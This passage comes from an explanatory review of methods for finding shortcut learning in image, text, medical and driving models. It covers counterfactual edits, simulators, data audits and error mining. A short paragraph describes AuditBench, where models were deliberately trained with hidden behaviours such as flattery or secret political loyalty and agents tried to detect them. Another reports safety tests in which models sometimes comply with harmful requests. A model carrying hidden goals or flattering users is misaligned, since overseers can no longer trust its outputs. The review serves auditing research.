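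Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, measured how often that assumption fails. They found the word that most influenced a classifier's output and either deleted it or had a language model soften it, for example from "superb" to "good". They kept an edit only if a second model judged that each version followed from the other and the new sentence was not much less natural than the old. For one small model that classified film reviews, deletion changed the predicted label in 17.57% of cases, but the figure was 1.71% when they counted only edits that passed both checks. Most of the apparent brittleness came from edits that failed the checks, often because they deleted the opinion itself.

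The checks also let some bad edits through. In one of Chen and Besenk's examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which scores within both limits. A classifier that switched to "negative" would arguably be right. People who rated a sample of the edits judged that 78.1% of those with inserted words, like this one, kept the original label. Chen and Besenk also chose the limits after looking at how the edits scored, which they acknowledge may have biased the results.

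### Removing the part that should matter

A tester can also remove the evidence the model is supposed to use. If the model still does well, it must be using something else. In *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*, Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) did this with a system that looked for pancreatic cancer in CT scans. They blanked out the pancreas and any tumour in every scan.

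Mahmood and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen cancer scan a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the pass mark for scans with the pancreas blanked out was "around 0.5". A model trained and tested on these blanked scans reached 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.0), compared with 0.95 for one trained and tested on complete scans, so the data contained a cue other than the pancreas. They also tested the complete-scan model on the blanked scans to see whether it was using such a cue, and it did about as well as it had on complete scans.

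A test that removes the relevant part of an image has to remove every trace of it. Blanking out the pancreas leaves a hole, and the shape of the hole might reveal a tumour. In a second test, the researchers subtracted neighbouring slices from each other to cancel the anatomy, then averaged small uniform patches of what was left to produce images of pure scanner noise. A system trained on these images reached 0.98, so the shape of the hole cannot be the only explanation.

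The likely explanation is that all the healthy scans came from one public collection, made on Philips and Siemens machines, and all the cancer scans came from another, made on General Electric machines. A model could therefore separate the two groups by scanner without detecting a tumour. The tests cannot confirm this explanation, because they detect a spurious cue without identifying it.

"Around 0.5" is also an imprecise pass mark with so little data. Each test set had only 9 healthy and 8 cancer scans, and a model that guesses could easily score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 on one such set. Results of 0.97 and 0.98, averaged over five splits of the data, are far above what guessing would produce, but an average of 0.65 would have been hard to interpret.

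### Editing pictures with a generative model

Cutting animals out and pasting them onto new backgrounds is slow and can leave visible edges. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automated the job in four steps. One model writes a caption for a test photograph. A language model then changes one thing in the caption, such as the background or an adjective, without changing the labelled object. An image generator redraws the photograph to match the new caption, and the tester compares the classifier's predictions for the two pictures. When one edit replaced the huskies pulling a dog sled with schnauzers, the classifier no longer recognised the sled.

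The redrawing could itself confuse a classifier, so Prabhu and colleagues also had the generator reproduce each photograph without edits. The table gives accuracy on 15 kinds of object that image models often recognise by their surroundings.

| Model | Original photographs | Redrawn without an edit | Redrawn with an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
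| ConvNext | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

The middle column shows that redrawing alone does almost no harm, but it does not cover mistakes the generator makes while editing. Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited pictures and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the label is wrong for the other 5%, that alone could lower a model's accuracy by up to five points, compared with the drops of four to eight points in the table.

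The image generator sometimes changed details that the caption edit did not call for. When it turned a woman into a lifeguard, it also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscles. Such a picture is not a true counterfactual pair with the original, so a changed answer could be due to any of the differences.

### Staging situations in a simulator

A self-driving system makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes what its sensors pick up next. Separate pictures cannot test this, so developers also run the system in simulated scenes. Road tests alone would take too long. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change can mean gathering new evidence.

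A good system rarely fails, even in a simulator. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a scene where another vehicle cuts in ahead of it. At each moment, they added an error to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. A much simpler driving model, common in academic work, crashed in 40.1% of its random runs.

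They then tried two ways of searching for the errors that matter. Adaptive stress testing trains a second program to choose the errors, with higher rewards for collisions and for errors that are likely under the assumed sensor noise. It caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, though mostly by variations on one pattern. Diffusion-based failure sampling starts with random error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generator to produce more like them, and repeats. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from errors that were much more likely. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, so only five were failures of the planner.

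These percentages do not estimate how often the truck would crash, because the searches pick dangerous errors on purpose. *Importance sampling* can correct for that. Kruse (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, explains that it draws extra samples from the dangerous region and then gives each one a weight to undo the bias. If p(x) is the probability of an error sequence in the world and q(x) its probability in the test, then

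P(failure) ≈ (1/N) Σ 1[run *i* fails] × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Suppose a sensor fault occurs on one trip in 10,000, and a tester puts it into half of 1,000 simulated trips. Each trip with the fault gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 100 of those trips end in a crash and none of the others do, the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or one crash in 50,000 trips.

The estimate is only as accurate as p. Warner and colleagues assumed a maximum permitted noise level instead of measuring a real sensor, and argued that any sensor within that limit should be at least as safe. But their noise model draws each moment's error independently, whereas a real sensor might stay wrong in the same direction for several seconds. Such errors could be within the limit and still be more dangerous than the modelled ones.

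The simulator can also be wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one the *reality gap* and describe two ways it can make a test result wrong. If the simulated road has too much grip in the rain, the truck stops in time and the test misses a failure. If simulated pedestrians look so unnatural that the camera software doesn't detect them, the test produces a false failure, and engineers waste time on a problem the simulator caused.

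One remedy is to make part of the test real. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, for example, a physical truck on an empty track reacts to virtual traffic. This only partly closes the gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of this gap and found that only 61 used more than one of four types of measure: sensor signals, driving behaviour, vehicle physics and safety outcomes. Even those measurements do not show which mismatches change a test's result; more realistic images, for example, may not affect whether the truck crashes.

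The gap between simulation and reality is hardest to check for the rare scenes that developers most want to simulate. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) uses a generative model to produce matching camera and lidar (laser-scanner) data for scenes such as a tornado, a flooded street or a driver going off the road. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the company drives billions of virtual miles, compared with nearly 200 million real miles without a driver, and its cars have never encountered some of the situations it simulates. Waymo has no recordings of its own from those situations to compare with the simulation.

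Regulators now ask for evidence about the simulator as well as the car. A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists validated virtual test environments among the requirements. UN News (2026) reports that virtual tools must meet "strict credibility criteria". A proposed UN technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to combine virtual tests with track and real-road tests.

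### Running the same prompt many times

A photo classifier normally gives the same answer each time it gets the same picture, but a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. A single run can't show how often the model fails, which a company needs to know if its model will get the same request thousands of times.

Broadwater (2026) describes Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. The method treats each run of a prompt as an independent trial with failure probability *p* and estimates *p* as the number of failures divided by the number of runs, N. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^N. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, three runs miss the problem 86% of the time and fifty runs miss it 8% of the time. The same prompt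 would fail about 500 times in 10,000 uses.

Broadwater tested four models on about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark. With three runs per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. With 20 to 100 runs, the failure rates of some models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimates stabilized after 20 to 50 runs.

Turning down the randomness did not eliminate failures. In a separate trial with one small model, 7.6% of answers failed at temperature 1 and 5.5% failed at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next word. Some of the failures at temperature 0 may come from prompts that fail every time, which a single run would catch.

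If the runs are independent, the expected share of failures is the same for three runs as for a hundred, so Broadwater's conclusion that a few runs systematically underestimate the risk does not hold for the average. But with three runs, each prompt can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a tester cannot tell a prompt that never fails from one that fails occasionally.

Randomness also affects counterfactual pairs. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications and finds that swapping the first name changes 12% of the decisions. If running the same application twice changes 10% of them, most of the changes seen after the swap have nothing to do with the name. The bank has to run each version many times and compare how often the model approves the loan under each name.

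## How are shortcuts found that nobody thought to test for?

Every stress test described so far began with someone choosing a feature to vary, such as the ground or a first name. This works only if the tester already suspects that feature. Other methods find features to test by searching the training data, the model's mistakes, its responses to altered inputs or its internal workings.

Identifying a suspected shortcut also helps with repairing the model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared several ways to correct a model that relies on a shortcut, and all but one needed group labels. These labels record each example's class and whether the misleading cue is present, so people must know what the cue is before they can write them.

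### Auditing the data before training

G-AUDIT looks for possible shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025) designed it for data with recorded attributes, such as each patient's age or the year of each picture. It calculates two numbers for every attribute.

*Utility* measures how much the attribute A reveals about the right answer Y:

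MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. In the invented test of 500 cows and 500 camels, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the animal. Knowing the ground reduces this to 0.29 bits, so the ground has a utility of 0.71. The utility would be zero if cows and camels stood on grass equally often. G-AUDIT also adjusts the result for chance and for the number of categories.

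*Detectability* measures how easily a model could infer the attribute from the input. A photographer's name might predict the animal perfectly, but a model can't use it as a shortcut if nothing in the photographs indicates who took them. G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the input, then measures how much that model's predictions reveal about the true values on examples held out from training.

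That model could guess grass just by recognising a cow. To prevent this, G-AUDIT trains separate predictors on cows and camels when the label causes the features, as it does here. It keeps the groups together when the features cause the label, as with the helpful reviews, because separating them by label would be misleading.

Drenkow and colleagues audited 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign.

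| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The researchers had resized every photograph to the same dimensions, but a network could still predict the original height. Image size has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic a photograph came from. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of two clinics, one of which specialises in cancer and has a different camera.

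A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so the researchers estimated how much damage such a shortcut could do. They added an artificial mark to the images. The mark had about the same utility as the real attribute but was perfectly detectable. They then trained a classifier on these images and tested it on others where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer, which lowered its AUC by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since a real correlation is more likely to weaken in use than to reverse completely.

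G-AUDIT can only test attributes that someone recorded. The skin collection's records included image size but not rulers or surgical ink, so the audit could find those only through a recorded attribute that tends to accompany them. G-AUDIT also cannot distinguish a shortcut from useful evidence. Age has some utility here, and a doctor might well want the model to use it. Drenkow and colleagues therefore have experts judge the attributes that score high on both measures.

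### Working back from mistakes

A tester can also start with a model's wrong answers and look for what misled it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, did this with models that answer questions about pictures:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions, and it got 11,225 wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o which errors a spurious correlation might explain and what the misleading cue was. This left 1,717 errors. Human reviewers accepted 194 of them and corrected the description of the cue where necessary.
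3. For each of the 194, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same right answer, one with the cue and one without. If an umbrella had made the model think it was raining, both scenes would be sunny but only one would contain an umbrella.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. Three models answered the question for every picture. The researchers kept a cue if it lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more.

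One study found 124 shortcuts. For example, models misclassified a person walking with ski poles as skiing and a person near a lake as wet. Generating the 3,880 pictures cost $310.40, but people also had to review 1,717 errors and check the pictures.

Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. The models answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions from the same sources correctly. They were 30 to 50 percentage points less accurate on the generated pictures that contained the misleading cue. OpenAI's o3, for example, fell from 85.5% to 50.0%. On the 124 original questions, no model did better than the 40.7% expected from guessing.

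The cue may not explain the whole loss, because the ordinary questions were a random sample and the other questions came from GPT-4o's errors. The 30-point threshold is also only three pictures out of ten, so a model that is right half the time with or without the cue would reach it by chance about 13% of the time. If three such models made independent errors, at least one would reach it about a third of the time. Nearly two thirds of the candidates passed (124 of 194), which is too many for chance alone to explain, but some may be false alarms.

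Searching through a model's errors cannot reveal a shortcut that gives the right answers on the test. For example, a model that relied on the cue outside the pancreas in the CT scans would have made few errors to examine. SpuriVerse also starts from the mistakes of a single model, and only two people, both on the research team, did the reviewing.

### Blurring the training images

A trained model's behaviour on its own training examples can also reveal a shortcut. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on Waterbirds, an image benchmark in which 95% of the training birds appear on their usual background, land or water. The method blurs each training image and flags it if the model's prediction changes.

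This method flagged 169 of the 240 birds on an unusual background (about 70%), compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. It also flagged 293 birds on their usual background, so only 36.6% of the flagged images showed a bird on an unusual one.

Kumar then retrained the model, sampling flagged and unflagged images of each class equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true group labels. The blur test gave about four fifths of the improvement that the true labels gave, without anyone labelling the backgrounds.

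Kumar's explanation is that the model classifies most birds with a shared rule but memorises the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers on them fragile. A simpler possibility is that the model falls back on the background, because blurring removes the details of the bird but leaves the colour of the water, and the background is misleading only for the exceptions. If so, the method would suit shortcuts based on large, coarse features but could fail for something like a small hospital tag, which blurring would erase. Kumar used only one dataset, one training run and one blur setting, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

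Like OODSelect, the blur test produces a set of examples but does not identify the cue. Someone still has to look through the 462 flagged images and notice what the exceptions have in common. If every waterbird in the training data were on water, there would be no exceptions to find.

### Finding suspicious words and phrases

Cues are easier to name in text, because a computer can search for particular words. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, first listed the words that a sentiment classifier gave the most weight. They then compared film reviews with reviews of other things, because "great" should matter everywhere but "Spielberg" is useful only for films. Some legitimate words, such as "ambitious", are also useful only for films, so the researchers also replaced each suspect word with similar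 ones and checked whether accuracy fell. In one review of a remote control, changing "iPhone" to "ipod" turned a positive prediction negative.

This approach misses shortcuts that both datasets share, and Wang and colleagues mostly looked at single words. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model read examples without their labels and suggest patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A pattern might be "the second sentence contains a negation" or "the answer has more than five bullet points". UNMASK keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

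A pattern associated with one label in the training data may be a shortcut, so the next step is to test whether a particular model relies on it. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same, and UNMASK measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. Ravuru and Srivastava applied this test to classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns in the training data, BERT relied on nine, and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger initial training, relied on six. One pattern raised the odds of a particular label tenfold, but neither model relied on it.

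When people checked 100 of the rewritten examples, 94 still had the right label. Patterns that occur together often disappear together in the rewriting, so UNMASK can overstate the effect of each one. It also misses cues that are hard to express in code, such as a topic or a writing style.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability methods are meant to explain how a model reaches its answers. The most familiar kind, feature attribution, produces a heat map of the parts of an input that influenced the output. It has exposed some shortcuts, including one in a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. However, reading thousands of maps takes a long time. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes an early attempt to speed this up by using a computer to group similar maps, which researchers then inspected by group.

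Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether post hoc explanations reveal shortcuts when the tester doesn't know what to look for. They trained models on images with an added cue for one class (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background), confirmed that the models relied on it, then compared these models' explanations with those of normal models.

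The heat maps worked when the tester knew about a visible cue and looked at an image that contained it. They were less effective for the blurred background. On images without the cue, which might be all that an unsuspecting tester looks at, the methods could not reliably distinguish models that relied on the cue from those that did not. Some heat maps also highlighted the cue for models that ignored it.

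Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped participants spot the shortcut unless the researchers had told them about possible cues. Even then, there was evidence that only one method helped, and only for visible cues. That method measures how much the model depends on a concept the user has to supply. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, says in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown cues, and proposes a common score for comparing them.

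Newer work tries to put the explanations into words. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the sections of recordings that most influenced a classifier, had audio models describe them, and used a language model to find recurring themes in the descriptions. This revealed a classifier that used laughter to predict applause. A person still has to decide which themes are suspicious, but can read a short list instead of listening to every section.

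Another option is to combine several detectors. *ShortKit-ML* applies 12 of them to the internal representations of medical image models. On artificial data with no shortcut, three detectors raised false alarms. Requiring at least seven to agree eliminated these, but that rule would have missed the weakest shortcut tested, which only five detected.

Even with better heat maps, testers could not use the training data alone to tell a shortcut from a legitimate feature if the two always appear together. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons is active whenever the translation uses a masculine word. The training data cannot show whether the neuron responds to "man" or to "doctor", which would be a shortcut. The tester needs sentences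 that separate the two, and must already suspect this particular shortcut to write them.

### When the model is available only through an interface

Companies often use a model that runs on someone else's servers, so they can see only what they send and what comes back. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only these inputs and outputs. A language model reads 30 typical inputs, such as job applications, and suggests features that might affect the decision. To test a feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without. The method then compares the tested model's decisions on the two versions.

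The test counts how many decisions switch from no to yes and how many switch from yes to no. Random variation in a model's answers should produce about as many of each, so only a clear imbalance counts as evidence. The pipeline also requires stronger evidence when it tests more features, since some would otherwise pass by luck.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They found several influences on these decisions that earlier manual studies had not covered, including formal writing and proficiency in English. One model, QwQ-32B, accepted job applicants at a rate 4 percentage points higher when their applications showed that they spoke Spanish, which may or may not be a shortcut, depending on the job.

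The pipeline discards features that often appear in a model's stated reasons, because the researchers were looking for hidden influences. Spanish appeared too often in the other six models' stated reasons to count as hidden. A tester looking for shortcuts should keep such features, since a stated reason can still be a bad one. The method will also miss any cue that the language model doesn't propose after reading 30 examples.

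Access to a model's internals may help less than expected. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent investigate them. As in a search for unknown shortcuts, the agent did not know what it was looking for, although these behaviours are not statistical shortcuts. With ordinary chat alone, one of its ten final guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, added little. The best tools generated many varied prompts and raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. But these tools start the model's reply for it or bypass the chat format, which not every commercial interface allows.

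The table compares what the main methods need.

| Method | Data | Access to the model | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-AUDIT | Labelled examples with recorded attributes | None | Judging which attributes are legitimate evidence |
| Error mining (SpuriVerse) | Test questions with answers | Answers | Reviewing errors and generated pictures |
| Blur test | Labelled training images | Answers; retraining to correct the model | Working out what flagged images share |
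| UNMASK | Labelled training texts | Predicted probabilities | Little, apart from checking the rewritten texts |
| Heat maps | Inputs, preferably with the cue | Usually internals | Interpreting the maps |
| Paired inputs written by a language model | Unlabelled inputs | Answers and stated reasons | Judging which influences are legitimate |

None of these methods needs group labels for an unknown cue, although G-AUDIT's recorded attributes serve the same purpose for the cues it can test. A company that can reach a model only through an interface can still mine its errors and compare paired inputs. It can also run G-AUDIT on its own test data to see whether the test would hide a shortcut. UNMASK's check on the model works if the interface returns probabilities. The blur test needs only the model's answers to flag images, but the images must come from the model's training data, which an outside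 company rarely has.

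## What have stress tests caught in image models and medical AI?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported models that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many took their X-rays of infected patients from one source and their other X-rays from another. A model could therefore use any difference between the sources, such as the style of the lettering on the images, to predict the diagnosis. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) tested whether models built this way relied on such differences.

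The researchers trained their own models by the published methods. Their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a public collection, compiled from scientific papers and websites. The second came from a single region of Spain and combined 1,596 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 96,270 others. The researchers expected fewer shortcuts in the second dataset because its sources were more alike.

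A model trained on the first dataset did well on held-out X-rays but lost half its predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Models trained on the Spanish data also did well on their own held-out X-rays and poorly on the other dataset, so collecting all the data from one region did not solve the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than shortcuts could explain the drop. Simpler models, which might have been less prone to shortcuts, showed the same drop. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently. X-rays printed in papers probably show clear signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish X-rays were labeled from laboratory tests, so some positive ones may have looked normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

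Heat maps then suggested which cues the models used. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, arrows that appeared only in the collection from papers, and the edges of the image. Heat maps can highlight a cue that a model ignores, as Adebayo and colleagues found, so edits to the images are better evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers of an infected and an uninfected patient. The marker more common among infected patients raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

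The researchers also trained a generative network to make uninfected patients' X-rays resemble those of infected patients, and the reverse. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, consistent with the effects of the real disease, but it also added and removed markers and changed the image borders. The data contained both real signs of COVID-19 and shortcuts, and a network could learn both.

Testing on another hospital's data is the usual safeguard against this. OODSelect showed that a model's average result can hide a subgroup of chest X-rays on which it fails, and DeGrave and colleagues showed that the same shortcut can also work on the outside data. Suppose 60% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected patients are men at both hospitals. A model that labels every man infected and every woman uninfected would be right 60% of the time at either hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks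 could recognise a patient's sex in outside data too, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back.

The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared on outside data, which supports much of that claim. The rest of the claim depends on how much of the remaining half came from cues found in both the training data and the outside data, and the experiments show only that a model could use such cues.

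### Models that learn from scrambled data

Similar losses occur in many kinds of medical data. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024), Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues studied 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings (ECGs), lung sounds and hospital discharge notes from 207,487 patients. Like the test that blanked out the pancreas in CT scans, their test removed the evidence a model is supposed to use. They shuffled the pixels within each X-ray, the time points within each ECG, and the words and letters within each note.

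No doctor could interpret the result. What survives is the number of pixels at each brightness, or the number of times each letter occurs, which may reveal the scanner or the hospital ward. The researchers trained a second model on the scrambled data and used its AUC (0.5 for guessing) to correct the first model's score:

estimated outside AUC = held-out AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5

The table compares this estimate with the result on data from elsewhere.

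| Training data | Held-out | Scrambled | Estimated outside | Actual outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| CT scans (lung scarring and inflammation) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR, tested on CheXpert) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert, tested on MIMIC-CXR) | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
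| Discharge notes (predicting readmission) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Average over all datasets | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

In eight of eleven comparisons, the estimate came closer to the actual result than the held-out score did. It needs no outside data, so it is useful to a hospital that has only its own records. The two models trained on ordinary chest X-rays lost much less performance than the COVID-19 model. For CheXpert, the held-out score predicted the actual result better than the estimate did.

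The method assumes that a model trained on intact data uses the same cues as one trained on scrambled data, and to the same extent. It also assumes that those cues don't help on data from other places. The second assumption looks right on average, since models trained on scrambled data reached only 0.52 on scrambled data from other places. The exception was ECGs, where the figure was 0.60 and the method underestimated the outside result by 0.18. This may be because scrambling an ECG preserves its voltage range, which can carry medical information, since a thickened heart muscle often produces taller spikes. But the outside ECG set had only 157 patients, so the discrepancy could be partly chance.

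### Recognising the machine instead of the disease

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) found in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* that even photoacoustic imaging machines of the same make and model leave traces a network can learn. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the sound waves that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light, to map blood and oxygen. The technique is new, so datasets are small and researchers will have to pool images from several clinics.

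The team examined four machines of the same commercial model. The machines differed in sensor noise and laser energy, and some had broken or mistimed sensors that left streaks in the image. For two of the machines, the researchers had images of people with and without peripheral artery disease, which narrows the blood vessels of the limbs. They interpolated data for the broken sensors, corrected the mistimed ones, filtered out ring-shaped noise and aligned the images by depth.

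After these corrections, a network could still identify which machine had made an image, with an AUC of 1.0. Its AUC from only a 3 by 3 millimetre square, about 1% of the picture, was 0.98 with all the laser's wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

Bender and colleagues then trained networks to detect the disease, and varied how strongly it was linked to one machine in the training data. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 for no link and 1 or −1 for a perfect one. If both machines have equal numbers of patients and half of all patients are ill, a phi of 0.5 means that 75% of patients on one machine are ill, compared with 25% on the other. A network trained on data with a phi of 0.5 did well when the test data had the same link, but its AUC fell steadily as the link weakened or reversed. When the link in the training data was perfect, the network's answers depended entirely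 on the machine.

Networks trained without a link worked about equally well on both machines. The traces were still in the images but did no harm, because they did not predict the answer. These were research models, and the researchers introduced the link on purpose. A real study could easily acquire one, for instance if a hospital scans its patients on one machine and a university scans healthy volunteers on another. The same group had already reported a different shortcut in such models, which leads to sex bias (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*).

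The tiny squares are a problem for a popular remedy, which is to train the model to use the relevant part of the image. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a second network to compare the classifier's heat map with an outline of the lungs, and adjust the classifier until the two look alike. They measure how much of the heat map still falls outside the lungs and how often a prediction changes when they rotate the image. The training should discourage a model from using a marker in the corner, but it may do little about a scanner's noise or contrast, which also affects the pixels inside the lungs.

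Their test data adds to this doubt. They used a public collection of 21,165 X-rays, which has the same size and categories as the one behind Ong Ly and colleagues' COVID-19 result. A model could score 0.99 on that collection but only 0.64 at another hospital, so a high score on its held-out images is weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

### Recognising objects by their outline

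Image networks can have trouble recognizing an object by its outline. An early test, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the surface of a different object and showed them to the network VGG-19. The network's first choice matched the shape for only 5 of the 40. On average, the correct shape ranked 209th among its possible answers. Shape counted for more than surface with tools and other rigid objects, but for less with animals.

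The weakness has persisted even as networks have improved. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and their colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of different designs and training methods, the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz reported in September 2026 (*KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*). The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, some became patches of texture, such as fur, without an outline, and others became many small copies of the object that filled the frame, which kept the details but destroyed the overall shape. Every network did worse than people on the silhouettes, and none reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions.

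One network might perform poorly because of its design, but that is unlikely to explain poor results across 200 varied networks. A separate experiment with broken outlines also found poor performance across many networks. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which showed 50 people and 1,038 networks fragmented drawings from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. People stayed highly accurate even when the fragments were sparse, according to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), whereas most of the networks performed near chance.

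The results in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) suggest that image networks are worse than people at recognising both shape and texture, and much worse at shape. This differs slightly from the usual explanation, which is that networks rely more on texture than on shape. The test pictures combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. Five of the best networks identified the shape somewhat more often than the texture, in 35% of trials compared with 27%. People were right in 87% of trials when asked about the shape and in 56% when asked about the texture. The networks were at a disadvantage because they gave a single answer that could match only one of the two cues, but even their combined score of 62% is well below 87%.

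*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the usual explanation that these networks favour texture. Its researchers suppressed one feature at a time, because pictures with conflicting cues force a network to choose between them. They blurred pictures to remove texture, made them grey to remove colour, shuffled large pieces to break up the overall shape, and rotated small pieces in place to disrupt only the local shape. A network that depended mainly on local shape, such as the curve of a beak, might cope without texture and still fail on a silhouette. That would reconcile the two sets of results, but it remains a conjecture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) also reports differences between networks that ordinary measures do not reveal.

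Whether any of this counts as a failure depends on what the model has to do. Fur is good evidence that a photograph shows a cat, and an app that sorts holiday pictures may never be given a silhouette. But a car's vision system might have to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun, when little more than the outline is visible.

### Medical questions without the picture

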